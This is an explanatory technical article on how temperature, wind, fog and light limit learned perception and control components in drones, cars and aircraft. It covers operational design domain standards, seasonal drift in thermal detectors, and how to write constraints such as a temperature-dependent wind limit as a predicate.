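# Environmental Constraints on Learned Components in Autonomous Systems

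## Learned components and the physical conditions around them

An environmental constraint is a stated condition on a machine's physical surroundings, such as "wind below 8 metres per second" or "no fog", under which engineers claim that part of the machine works. Autonomous systems (cars, drones, aircraft and robots that carry out a task with little or no human control) need such constraints above all for their learned components. A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of programming it. A typical example is a neural network that detects runways in camera images. To train it, engineers collect many images, mark the runway in each, and run a procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output agrees with the marks.

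A learned component's training examples take the place of a written specification of its function, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains. The set of examples is always incomplete, because nobody can photograph every runway in every light. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples will produce an output between theirs. Some learning algorithms have trouble even with that, and the assumption does not apply to inputs well outside the examples. Engineers can often work out a programmed component's weather limits from its formula and hardware, but a learned component's limits depend on its data and stay implicit until someone finds them and writes them down.

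### Perception and control

Learned components do two main jobs, perception and control. A perception component turns sensor data into an estimate of the world, such as a pedestrian 20 metres ahead or a runway 3 degrees to the left. A control component turns such an estimate into a command, such as a steering angle or a motor speed. Real machines contain several of each, often with a planning stage in between. In the typical self-driving car that the National Academies describe, the perception part alone has eight computer-vision components, and engineers may build the control part with classical methods, machine learning or a mixture.

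A little notation shows where the physical conditions come in. Let $x$ be the true state of the machine and its surroundings (positions, speeds), $e$ the environmental conditions, $s$ the sensor data, $\hat{x}$ the estimate and $u$ the command. One pass through the loop is then

$$s = S(x, e), \qquad \hat{x} = h(s), \qquad u = g(\hat{x}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = F(x, u, e).$$

The perception component is $h$ and the control component is $g$. Two physical functions surround them. $S$ describes how a scene turns into sensor data, and $F$ describes how the machine moves under a command. The conditions $e$ appear in both functions, so they affect perception and control separately. For example, rain changes the image of a given scene, and wind changes how the machine moves under a given command. Neither $h$ nor $g$ receives $e$ as an input unless the designers add a sensor for it or the component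 can infer it from its other inputs. A detector that has only received sharp images, for example, has no separate signal for fog.

Perception components mostly learn from labelled examples, like the runway images above. Control components may instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. In both cases, what the component learns depends on the conditions present during training.

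### Environmental variables and why their values are uncertain

An environmental variable is a measurable physical condition outside the system. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists air temperature and pressure, wind, humidity, rain, snow, ice and dust, and for optical sensors also brightness, contrast and blur. It separates these variables from operational parameters such as altitude and pitch angle, which describe the machine's own state, and from the health of its parts, such as whether a sensor has failed. Blur is a borderline case, since a shaking camera causes it as readily as fog does.

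Omitting a variable from the list can cause errors that no check on the remaining variables will catch. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned model for aircraft take-off that receives altitude and Mach number, the ratio of airspeed to the speed of sound, but not temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so on a hot day the same airspeed yields a lower Mach number, and the model responds as if the aircraft were slower. Altitude and Mach number both stay within their stated ranges throughout. The reasoning holds, although the figures are notional and exaggerate the effect. The model responds as if to Mach 0.225 at a point they place at Mach 0.3, whereas warming from 15 °C to 40 °C lowers the Mach number at a given airspeed by only about 4 per cent.

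Environmental variables are also correlated. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the example of a camera system that detects obstacles. Heavy rain reduces visibility, snow falls mainly in winter, when the sun is lower, and fog is more likely in the morning and evening than at midday. The model therefore includes season, time of day and temperature as common factors that link rain, visibility and the position of the sun. A tester who tries snow on one day and a low sun on another may never test the two together, although the combination is common on January mornings.

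The value of an environmental variable on any particular trip is uncertain because conditions vary over time and from place to place, instruments measure them with error, and forecasts can be wrong.

Wind can change during a mission. *Towards Integrating Formal Verification of Autonomous Robots with Battery Prognostics* (2019) contains a deliberately simple model of this for a drone that inspects wind turbines. The wind is either low or high, and the drone takes off only when it is low. Before each of the drone's actions, the wind may switch level with a fixed probability $p$, so the chance that it stays low through $n$ actions is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 20$, values chosen here only to illustrate, that chance is about 0.36, so on nearly two missions in three a drone that took off within its limit would later fly in high wind. Real wind has gusts and trends, so its changes are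 not independent as they are in the model, but a condition that holds at take-off may still not hold ten minutes later. Variation between places can cause just as much trouble. For example, a car trained only on data from Arizona may struggle in Boston, where snow is common (*The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*, 2024). A difference between the data a component learned from and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

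Temperature illustrates the effect of measurement error. Suppose a component has a lower limit of 0 °C and the onboard thermometer errs by up to 2 °C, perhaps because it sits close to warm electronics. A reading of 1 °C could then mean that the air is below freezing. If the reading is $\hat{T}$ and the error is at most $\delta$, the true temperature is guaranteed to respect the limit only when $\hat{T} \geq 0 + \delta$. The aircraft must therefore stay on the ground at some temperatures at which it could safely fly. Fog is harder to measure than temperature. A car may have to use computer vision to detect it, and the National Academies warn that if this check relies on a learned component, that component's errors become errors about whether the car may drive at all.

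People plan trips before they know the weather, so they rely on forecasts. A forecast can give probabilities for temperature, wind and rain instead of single values. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022), a work on planning by splitting a task into smaller ones, describes how this uncertainty makes the cost of each driving action of an electric car uncertain too. A 70 per cent chance of temperatures above freezing may be enough for drawing up tomorrow's schedule, but it does not establish that a component will be within its limits during the trip.

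### Operational domain and operational design domain

In the notation above, an environmental constraint is a set $C$ of values of $e$, together with the claim that the component performs to a stated standard whenever $e$ lies in $C$. The claim doesn't cover values outside $C$, where the component may fail or may work well without anyone having shown it.

Engineers place such constraints within two broader descriptions, the operational domain (OD) and the operational design domain (ODD). The OD consists of all foreseeable conditions in which the whole product should work, starting from what customers and operators need. An ODD consists of the conditions under which a given system or component is designed to function, which may include geography, time of day or traffic as well as weather. An environmental constraint is the part of an ODD that concerns the physical surroundings. Each layer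 of a machine can have its own ODD, and these may differ, so it should be clear whether an ODD describes the system, one of its parts or a single learned model. Kaakai and colleagues note that the ODD of a learned model may equal the OD of the whole product, cover only part of it, or extend beyond it to give some margin.

The term operational design domain (ODD) began with automated driving. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, defined it in J3016, its standard on levels of driving automation. A car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather has a simple ODD. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, later adapted the J3016 definition in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It applied the term to the ML constituent, which is one or more learned models together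 with the processing steps before and after them. Aviation engineers had long recorded the operating conditions of whole aircraft, but EASA considered such a description too coarse for the people who must select training data for one network inside the aircraft. They need the range of each parameter, how often each value occurs, and which ranges depend on one another.

Kaakai and colleagues write that aviation could not adopt the car industry's standards unchanged because it has a different regulatory system, stricter demands for evidence and established engineering practices that any new method must fit. The aviation guidance is also still changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the human user is remote or absent, both of which Issue 02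 left out.

Usage differs between fields. The National Academies write "OD" for the limits of a car that drives only on freeways in daytime, where a car maker would say "ODD". A written ODD is also always an approximation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the range of a single parameter can be fairly obvious, but the links between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something as complex as weather.

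### An invented delivery drone

An invented example, with invented figures, helps to keep these terms apart. A drone carries parcels across a town and sets them down on marked pads in gardens and courtyards.

Its perception component is a landing-pad detector. A camera under the drone photographs the ground, and a neural network estimates from each picture where the pad lies relative to the drone. Its control component is a learned wind compensator. It uses estimates of the drone's position, speed and tilt to correct the motor commands, keeping the drone on course against the push of the wind, which is called a disturbance. Engineers trained the compensator on flights in winds of up to 8 m/s.

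The drone also carries a backup controller that uses no learning. It follows a fixed formula in which the motors push the drone back harder the further it has drifted from its path and the faster it is drifting. This controller holds the drone less steadily than the compensator does on an ordinary breezy day, but its behaviour does not depend on training data, and engineers can calculate much of that behaviour in advance from the drone's mass and thrust. A fallback is what a system does when a constraint no longer holds. Switching to this controller is one possible fallback, and landing early is another.

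The operator wants deliveries all year round, at dusk as well as at noon, and on some days with winds above 8 m/s. Those conditions belong to the drone's OD. The compensator's ODD is less clear than it looks. Its training covered winds up to 8 m/s, but this does not establish a limit of safe flight. Perhaps most training flights took place in a light breeze and only a handful near 8 m/s. Perhaps the wind was steady on all of them, and the compensator does badly in gusts at 6 m/s. It may also cope well with winds of 9 m/s.

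Regulators face the same difficulty when they assess an applicant's system. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask an applicant where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones, and how the operator will detect a loss of performance after deployment. For the drone, the engineers who write the constraint have to decide which variables to include (wind speed alone, or also gusts, temperature and light), what limits to set for each, and whether those limits depend on one another. They also have to decide what evidence to base the limits on, such as the training record, test flights or a mathematical proof, and who or what will check them, such as a dispatcher with a forecast before take-off or a sensor on the drone throughout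 the flight.

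## How temperature, wind and light make learned components fail

Physical conditions affect a learned component in three ways. They change the sensor data, through the function $S$ above, and act on the machine, through $F$. Designers may also feed the model a condition directly, such as air temperature or wind speed, along with its other inputs. Engineers need to distinguish them because the remedies differ. A better camera may help a drone whose detector misses the landing pad, but not one whose motors are too weak.

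### Changes in the sensor data

The effect of fog follows a simple formula. Water droplets scatter away part of the light on its way from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens. If an object of brightness $J$ lies at distance $d$, the camera records

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself and $\beta$ measures its density. The difference in brightness between a white marking and the dark ground beside it therefore shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. In fog with a visibility of 300 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.01 per metre, so 61 per cent of the contrast survives at 50 metres and only 22 per cent at 150. A neural network that detects objects responds to patterns of such differences. As they shrink, its responses weaken, its score for the object drops below the threshold for a detection, and it reports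 nothing where the object stands. The camera's random noise does not shrink with the contrast, so beyond some distance the marking disappears into the noise and no processing can recover it.

The National Academies distinguish two causes of error in computer vision, ambiguous signals and imperfect learning. They associate ambiguous signals with distant objects, low light, rain, fog, snow, smoke and dust. Better training can reduce errors caused by imperfect learning, but it cannot recover information the camera did not capture.

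Heat also adds noise to camera images. Each pixel of an ordinary camera counts electrons freed by light, but heat frees some too, and by a common rule of thumb their number doubles with every 6 to 8 °C of warming. Between 20 °C and 50 °C, that number grows 13- to 32-fold, and the resulting random noise, which grows with its square root, increases about four- to sixfold. This hardly matters in full daylight, when light frees far more electrons than heat does. At dusk, with the sensor still hot from the afternoon, the noise can give a smooth lawn a grainy texture that no training image contained. Glare, a known difficulty for cameras that guide landing aircraft, destroys information by driving pixels to their maximum value, regardless of what lies behind it.

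Engineers can correct some sensor errors before the data reach the learned component. *F3S* (2021) describes a fever-screening system whose thermal camera readings drift as the surroundings warm or cool. The designers put a reference object of known temperature in the camera's view, and software adjusts the camera's settings whenever the camera misreads that object's temperature. In one example the reading was off by 5 degrees, more than a mild fever adds to body temperature.

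A correction of this kind works on slow drift but not on rapid jitter, so it helps to measure the two separately. *Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring* (2026) sets out a test for depth cameras, which measure distance. The camera runs for two hours in front of a target 2 metres away while a second instrument records how warm the camera gets. If $d_t$ is the average depth reading in frame $t$, the two measures are

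$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_t (d_t - d_0)^2}, \qquad \text{AAD} = \tfrac{1}{N-1}\sum_t |d_t - d_{t-1}|.$$

A reading that drifts by 2 centimetres as the camera warms up produces a large RMSE and a very small AAD, whereas jitter raises both.

### A thermal camera through the seasons

Thermal cameras also fail in a way that calibration cannot fix. They record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a pedestrian appears bright against cold ground. On a warm day the ground approaches the temperature of skin and clothing and the contrast fades, an effect called thermal crossover. On sun-heated paving the contrast can even reverse, so that the pedestrian appears dark against a bright background. Most thermal cameras also rescale brightness frame by frame to suit the scene, so the same temperature can produce different pixel values a minute apart. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026),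 in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, point out that public datasets rarely document this rescaling, and that the original signal generally cannot be recovered without that documentation.

In 2021, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues, in *Seasons in Drift*, measured what the seasons do to learned detectors. They mounted a thermal camera on the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, and over eight months kept a two-minute clip from every half hour, 298 hours in all. The Danish Meteorological Institute supplied weather readings at ten-minute intervals. The researchers then trained two widely used object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to find people in 100 images from February, and tested them on 100 images each from January, April and August. They began with winter for a reason that ChaLearn's *Track description* for a later competition on the same data makes explicit: objects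 vary least in thermal appearance in the cold. (ChaLearn organises machine-learning competitions.)

The table gives the detectors' mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more of the people and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the overlap between its box and the correct box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The temperatures are monthly averages.

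| Detector | Training images | January (−0.5 °C) | April (4.5 °C) | August (16.9 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 100 from the coldest February day | 0.801 | 0.539 | 0.524 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 from all of February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5 | 100 from February, 100 from March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 from the coldest February day | 0.676 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| Faster R-CNN | 100 from all of February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
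| Faster R-CNN | 100 from February, 100 from March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

When trained on images from all of February, YOLOv5 scored about two fifths lower in August than in January. April was only 5 °C warmer than January, yet YOLOv5 did about as badly in April as in August, and Faster R-CNN mostly did worse than in August. Temperature alone can't explain the April results. April was also the most humid month, averaging 97 per cent, and moist air absorbs infrared light.

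Nikolov and colleagues also compared performance with the weather for each image. Temperature and humidity had the strongest correlations, about 0.26 each for YOLOv5, and 0.35 and 0.46 for Faster R-CNN. The strongest of these accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, and the weakest for about 7 per cent. A temperature limit would therefore have predicted poor performance reasonably well by month, but much less reliably for individual images.

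The paper concludes that wind and precipitation had no influence. The wind result is roughly as expected, since wind can't push a fixed camera off course and can only ripple the water, swing a rope or shake the mount. Some of the other networks tested did have weak but statistically significant correlations with wind speed. The rain result is less trustworthy, because average precipitation was close to zero in seven of the eight months and the recordings therefore contained little rain.

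### Forces on the machine

Wind affects a flying machine mainly through force. In one second, a body with frontal area $A$ in a wind of speed $v$ meets a mass of air $\rho A v$, where $\rho$ is the density of the air. Each kilogram of that air carries momentum $v$, so the force grows with the square of the speed:

$$F_{\text{wind}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, C_d A\, v^2,$$

where $C_d$ is a number that depends on the body's shape. An increase from 8 to 12 m/s, which sounds like half as much again, multiplies the force by 2.25.

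The invented delivery drone, with further invented figures, shows how this leads to a wrong output. It weighs 4 kilograms and has a $C_d A$ of 0.15 square metres. To hover in a steady wind, it must tilt until the sideways part of its thrust balances the wind, which takes about 8.5 degrees at 8 m/s and about 18.6 degrees at 12 m/s. The learned compensator takes the tilt as an input, and no training flight in steady wind contained a hover at 18.6 degrees, so its output there depends on how the network extrapolates. Suppose it has in effect learned a curve of corrective force against wind speed. If the network extends that curve in a straight line at its 8 m/s slope, it supplies 89 per cent of the force needed at 12 m/s. If its output levels off at the 8 m/s value, it supplies 44 per cent, and the drone drifts away. Both versions fit the training flights equally well, so an engineer can't tell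 from the training record which one is on board. A controller that adapts during flight may correct part of the shortfall.

The tilt also disturbs perception. If a camera is fixed to the drone so that it points straight down in still air, a tilt of 18.6 degrees at a height of 10 metres shifts the centre of its view by more than 3 metres on the ground. The landing pad may then be at the edge of the image or outside it. A wind limit based only on the controller would not account for this shift.

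Temperature affects a drone through the air and the battery. At constant pressure, air density is inversely proportional to absolute temperature, so air at 35 °C is 13 per cent less dense than at −5 °C, and a rotor turning at a given speed produces 13 per cent less thrust. A controller that learned a fixed relation between motor command and thrust in winter will consistently produce too little thrust in summer. The force of a given wind also falls by 13 per cent, but the drone's weight does not change. Rotors that can lift 1.6 times the drone's weight at −5 °C can lift only 1.4 times its weight at 35 °C, so the thrust left to resist the wind falls by about a third.

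Cold makes the air denser but weakens the battery. Chemical reactions and the movement of charged particles inside the battery slow down, which raises its internal resistance $R$. The voltage that reaches the motors is $V = V_0 - IR$, where $V_0$ is the voltage without load and $I$ is the current. This voltage therefore drops most when the motors draw the most current, for example in a gust. A drone can hover steadily in the cold and still produce too little thrust when its controller commands full power.

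A learned controller's own corrections can also make a disturbance worse. The National Academies note that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers for complicated machines, but that relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour and crashes. A conventional designer would calculate how much delay or lost thrust a controller can tolerate before its corrections overshoot and grow, but good performance in a simulator does not establish that margin for a learned controller.

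### Weather readings as inputs

Some learned components take a weather reading as input, and that reading can shift while staying within the range seen in training. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) gives an example from forecasting heat consumption at a university building. The outside temperature averaged 6.24 °C in the training data and 5.55 °C in the test data, which counts as drift although both averages are ordinary for winter. Unlike values that never occurred in training, such a shift matters mainly if it makes a rare kind of day common, because learning methods reduce errors on common cases even when that increases errors on rare ones.

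In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested how changes in wind and date affect a model's predictions, using four years of minute-by-minute measurements from a merchant ship. The models predicted the power at the engine shaft from the ship's speed, its depth in the water, the time since its last hull cleaning, and the weather and sea conditions. The researchers divided the records into blocks by date and wind speed, with the highest wind band above force 5 on the Beaufort scale (a fresh breeze). They trained the models on some blocks, then tested them on other records from those blocks and on records from different winds and dates. An ordinary neural network had a typical error (root mean square) of 1,296 kilowatts in familiar conditions and 1,985 kilowatts, 53 per cent more, in shifted conditions. Averaging ten networks reduced these errors only slightly, to 1,264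 and 1,928 kilowatts.

A second experiment in the same work makes it doubtful that high wind readings in themselves caused the network's larger errors. Malinin and colleagues kept the inputs but replaced the measured power with the output of a physics model that uses only those inputs. With the same division by wind and date, the network's error rose only 3 per cent, from 1,084 to 1,116 kilowatts. Unfamiliar wind readings thus did little damage as long as the inputs contained everything that determined the answer. At sea, the inputs were incomplete because nobody recorded the water's temperature and salinity, marine growth had roughened the hull by an unknown amount, and some sensors had drifted. The researchers chose wind speed as a stand-in for the unmeasured state of the sea. Because they divided the data by wind and date together, their results don't show how much of the 53 per cent is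 due to each.

Their third test set concerns combinations of conditions. Captains rarely go fast in severe weather, so a network trained on real voyages may learn that bad weather implies low speed. The researchers generated 2.5 million artificial cases in which every input varied independently, so high speed in a storm was as common as any other combination. The ordinary network's error rose to 1,487 kilowatts, 37 per cent above its 1,084 on familiar cases. The error of a more rigid symbolic model from DeepSea, the company that supplied the data, rose by only 8 per cent, although that model was the worst of all on the real measurements. A component can therefore fail on an unfamiliar combination of speed and wind even if it has trained on every speed and every wind separately. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) has since used the ship data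 as one of its tests of performance under shifted conditions.

Weather can also be a changing input to a controller. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned controller to run the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Such a plant sheds heat through evaporation in outdoor towers when the air is cool and dry enough, and otherwise needs electric chillers, so the best settings depend on the weather. The controller received 50 readings every five minutes and chose 12 settings. A month of operation gave it about 10,000 training examples, all from that month's weather.

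Luo and colleagues dealt with the changing conditions in two ways. They retrained the controller every day on all the data so far, so that it followed the season. They also trained several networks side by side and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The controller could take an action only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \leq u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction for a quantity such as a water temperature, $\sigma$ the spread of the predictions, $\alpha$ a chosen degree of caution and $u$ the permitted maximum. The rule protects the plant only if the predictions are roughly right, and networks that share a gap in their data can agree on a wrong answer. The researchers accepted this because small violations were tolerable in these buildings. A drone beside a wall has less room for error.

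The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the existing rule-based controller at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The researchers alternated the two controllers from day to day so that a hot week would not skew the comparison. They did not measure how the learned controller would perform in weather missing from its training data.

### Training data as the specification

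The drone's backup controller shows how engineers can derive a conventional part's wind limit from its design. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it pushes back with 12 newtons for every metre of drift and that the drone may drift no more than 1 metre. In a steady wind the push and the wind force balance, so the highest tolerable wind is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 12}{\rho\, C_d A}} \approx 11.4 \text{ m/s}$$

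at ordinary air density. An engineer can work this out before the first flight and, since $\rho$ appears in the formula, can also say how the limit changes on a hot day. The calculation may still be wrong, because it ignores gusts and assumes that the motors can deliver the force. But those assumptions are explicit, and a colleague can find the missing gust by reading them.

The learned compensator has no such formula. Its millions of parameters determine what it does at 12 m/s, but none of them represents air density or drag. Its designers specified a set of training flights instead. The National Academies therefore conclude in finding 3-4 that designers must specify a learned component by how much training data it needs and in which dimensions the data must vary. They suggest collecting trial data first, then plotting accuracy against the number of examples (a learning curve) to estimate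 how many more examples a target accuracy requires. This curve predicts accuracy on data like those already collected, so a curve from summer flights can level off at high accuracy without showing how the component will perform in snow.

A component can also learn the wrong thing from the conditions in its data. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Test pictures from the same collection would not have revealed this, because the bears in those pictures were also in snow. The ship's network ran the same risk, since it could take bad weather as a sign of low speed.

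According to Finding 3-7, this problem is general, because the validity of a learned component depends on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. The most important is that the training data vary in every way that will matter. The finding applies particularly to components that recognise novel objects or unsuitable conditions. Spending more on testing would not be enough, because engineers would first need a complete list of the variations to check. Engineers who had thought of water salinity, for example, would have included it in the ship's inputs.

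Finding 3-8 is more critical, stating that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The National Academies conclude that developers must redesign these components to maintain a verified accuracy throughout their operational domain. They propose engineering the training data scenario by scenario, with stricter accuracy targets where errors would do more harm. This would at least prevent good average accuracy from hiding poor accuracy in a particular month, such as January, but it still depends on someone listing the scenarios.

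### Would broader training or larger models make limits unnecessary?

There is some support for the idea that, if components fail in conditions their data lacked, one could train a larger model on data from all conditions and drop the limits. When Nikolov and colleagues added 100 images from a week in March to the February images, both detectors improved in every test month, and YOLOv5's score rose from 0.483 to 0.611 in August. But the addition doubled the number of images as well as widening their range, and the January score rose too, so quantity probably accounts for part of the gain. When the number stayed at 100, variety did not help the detectors, which scored lower with images from the whole of February than with images from its coldest day. The paper's claim that variety improved all the models fits its results for the two autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild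 it) but not its results for the detectors.

Better methods can reduce the seasonal decline even without more data. In ChaLearn's *2022 Seasons in Drift Challenge at ECCV* (2022), entrants had a single February day to train on. The baseline detector scored 0.155 in January and 0.044 in September, while the leading entry scored 0.305 and 0.296, with a low of 0.231 in July. These scores are not comparable with those in the table. The leading entry's result is the best evidence for the optimists, because it shows that part of the baseline's decline came from poor training rather than the weather.

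*LTDv2* (2025), the much larger successor to the Aalborg collection, contains more than a million frames from nine months, almost 7 million labelled objects, and readings of temperature, humidity and solar radiation for each clip. Fourteen teams submitted final results to a competition on it, but *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) still reported failures that depended on the month. Working separately on the same data, Zaben and Islam (*Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, 2026) removed training steps that make sense only for colour pictures and varied image brightness to imitate ageing sensors and changing temperatures. This improved the overall score from the official baseline's 0.429 to 0.448, but their detector's mean average precision was 0.610 in February and only 0.438 in April.

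Larger models have helped less than better-chosen data. Lenhard and colleagues trained seven versions of two detector families to find drones in thermal images, the largest with almost 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. They used three datasets that together cover harbours, cities, forests, day and night, several seasons and fog. The choice of training data affected performance more than the model's size or generation. Even the best combination missed over 40 per cent of the drones, and it missed more when the drone was very small, when it flew in front of cluttered city backgrounds and during thermal crossover. In *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026) found that sending each image to specialised sub-networks according to its thermal appearance was more reliable across conditions than enlarging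 a single network.

Training a detector for its intended conditions can make it less robust. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tested infrared detectors that were first trained on ordinary colour photographs and then fine-tuned on infrared images. Detectors produced by standard fine-tuning did poorly on artificially degraded images, and blending the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning made them more robust. However, artificial degradation is only a rough substitute for weather.

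These results may not hold for much larger models. The biggest detector that Lenhard and colleagues trained had about 44 million parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. A much larger one might use context that these detectors ignore, such as the motion of a faint shape over several seconds, but it would need more computing power than a small drone can easily carry. The seasonal evidence is also limited, because most of it comes from one harbour.

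Some limits would remain no matter which model was used. When a person and the pavement behind them are the same temperature, a thermal image shows almost no contrast between them. If the hypothetical drone's rotors can lift 1.5 times its weight on a mild day, simple geometry gives a maximum steady wind of about 22 m/s in which it can hold its position, regardless of how many storms its training included. Below that maximum, training on more flights in strong wind may well raise the compensator's limit above 8 m/s. The engineers would then have to find the new limit after every retraining, because a retrained network can behave differently outside the range of its training data.

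## How an environmental constraint is written

An environmental constraint should give a test engineer, a dispatcher and an onboard program the same answer about whether the weather is within limits. A limit such as "not for use in strong wind" leaves a lot to the reader's judgement. The writer therefore has to specify what to measure, and how, before choosing any numbers.

### Variable, unit, place and period

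The engineers of the hypothetical delivery drone, whose figures are again invented, start with two variables, air temperature $T$ and wind speed $w$, and each needs a unit. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and software firms, writes standards for vehicle testing. The concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM's language for describing ODDs, requires units for everything except pure ratios. Leaving the unit out can cause serious errors. Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::EnvironmentalConditions Struct Reference* documents a data format for driving simulators that gives temperature in kelvin, so −5 °C arrives as 268. A program that compared kelvin readings with an upper limit of 40, meant as °C, would ground the drone in any weather.

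A wind speed reading also depends on where the instrument stands. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the first edition of the British specification PAS 1883, notes that the bands of the Beaufort scale strictly refer to measurements 10 metres above open, flat ground. A common rule of thumb is that wind speed over open country grows with the seventh root of height, so a reading of 8 m/s at 10 metres means about 10.3 m/s at 60 metres. A dispatcher who applied a drone's 10 m/s limit to the 10-metre reading would therefore send a drone flying at 60 metres into wind above its limit. Sensor height matters less for temperature, which usually changes by only about a third of a degree over the same 50 metres.

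The measurement period matters because wind speed changes from second to second. Khastgir requires both an average over a stated interval, for which he recommends 2 to 10 minutes, and a gust value, which is the highest average over any 3 seconds. Two days with the same ten-minute mean of 9 m/s might have gusts of 11 m/s and 15 m/s. Wind force grows with the square of the speed, so the stronger gust exerts 86 per cent more force. A long average also reacts slowly. If the wind blows at 5 m/s for nine minutes and then at 20 m/s for one, the ten-minute mean is only 6.5 m/s. The drone's engineers limit only the ten-minute mean at flight height, which keeps the example to two variables, but a real drone would also need a gust limit.

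Khastgir wants every rainfall figure given with the interval and area it covers, because rain at the vehicle's position can be much heavier than the average from a rain gauge or a radar pixel. For fog he suggests the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a beam of light from a standard lamp falls to 5 per cent of its strength. This is the visibility $V$ used in the previous section's fog calculation, since $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives $\beta \approx 3/V$. It applies only to visible light, so a thermal camera or a radar needs a measure at its own wavelength.

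### A condition that joins temperature and wind

The engineers now set limits. The drone may fly between −10 and 40 °C, in a mean wind of at most 10 m/s. But a cold battery delivers less power just when a gust demands more, so they add a condition that joins the two variables: for each degree below 5 °C, the wind limit falls by 0.2 m/s. As a formula,

$$w_{\max}(T) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } T \geq 5, \\ 10 - 0.2\,(5 - T) & \text{if } T < 5. \end{cases}$$

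At −5 °C the wind limit is $10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 8$ m/s. The drone must not take off in a 9 m/s wind at this temperature, even though both values are within their separate ranges (−10 to 40 °C and below 10 m/s).

In logical terms the whole constraint is a predicate, a function that takes a vector of conditions $e = (T, w)$ and returns true or false:

$$C(T, w) = (-10 \leq T \leq 40) \;\wedge\; (0 \leq w \leq 10) \;\wedge\; (T < 5 \Rightarrow w \leq 9 + 0.2\,T).$$

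The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The part with the arrow is false only when the temperature is below 5 °C and the wind exceeds $9 + 0.2\,T$, which is the lower line of the formula above, multiplied out. Christensen and colleagues generalise this to a vector of $n$ parameters and any number of predicates. The permitted region is the set of points that satisfy every predicate.

A predicate must be either true or false, so it cannot express "probably". ASAM requires OpenODD to classify every situation, including fuzzy ones, as either inside or outside the ODD. At −5 °C, for example, the drone may fly in wind of 8.0 m/s but not 8.1 m/s, although it behaves almost the same in both. The limit is sharp because a decision has to be made, not because the physics changes there.

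Joining variables has a side effect on measurement. If the anemometer can be wrong by 0.5 m/s and the thermometer by 2 °C, the engineers have to allow for both errors in the wind limit, because a thermometer that reads too warm makes that limit too generous. In the cold part of the range, the readings $\hat{w}$ and $\hat{T}$ must satisfy

$$\hat{w} + 0.5 \leq 9 + 0.2\,(\hat{T} - 2),$$

which at a reading of −5 °C leaves a limit of 7.1 m/s instead of 8.

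### Wind and temperature in the standards

The most developed rules for writing environmental conditions are those for road vehicles, and at first they gave temperature little attention. Khastgir's specification sets requirements for wind, rainfall, snowfall, particulates and illumination. Temperature appears only in a note, which lists it with humidity, hail and solar flares as something developers may consider. This suits cars better than drones, because a moderate change in air temperature affects a car's grip and cameras less than it affects a drone's rotors and small battery.

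ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the international standard that grew out of this work, has a separate clause on ambient air temperature as a weather attribute, before those on wind, rainfall and snowfall. The first edition, published in August 2023, is still current. BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the 2020 edition of PAS 1883 on 25 March 2025. Its successor, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying the ISO standard and leaves out what that standard has superseded. In its proposal for the revision, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, BSI promised detailed examples of how to describe wind and rainfall in space and time. BSI also publishes a taxonomy for future flight systems, Flex 1904, and released version 2.0 in March 2025 (BSI, 2025). For a drone's engineers, this taxonomy is a better starting point than a standard for cars.

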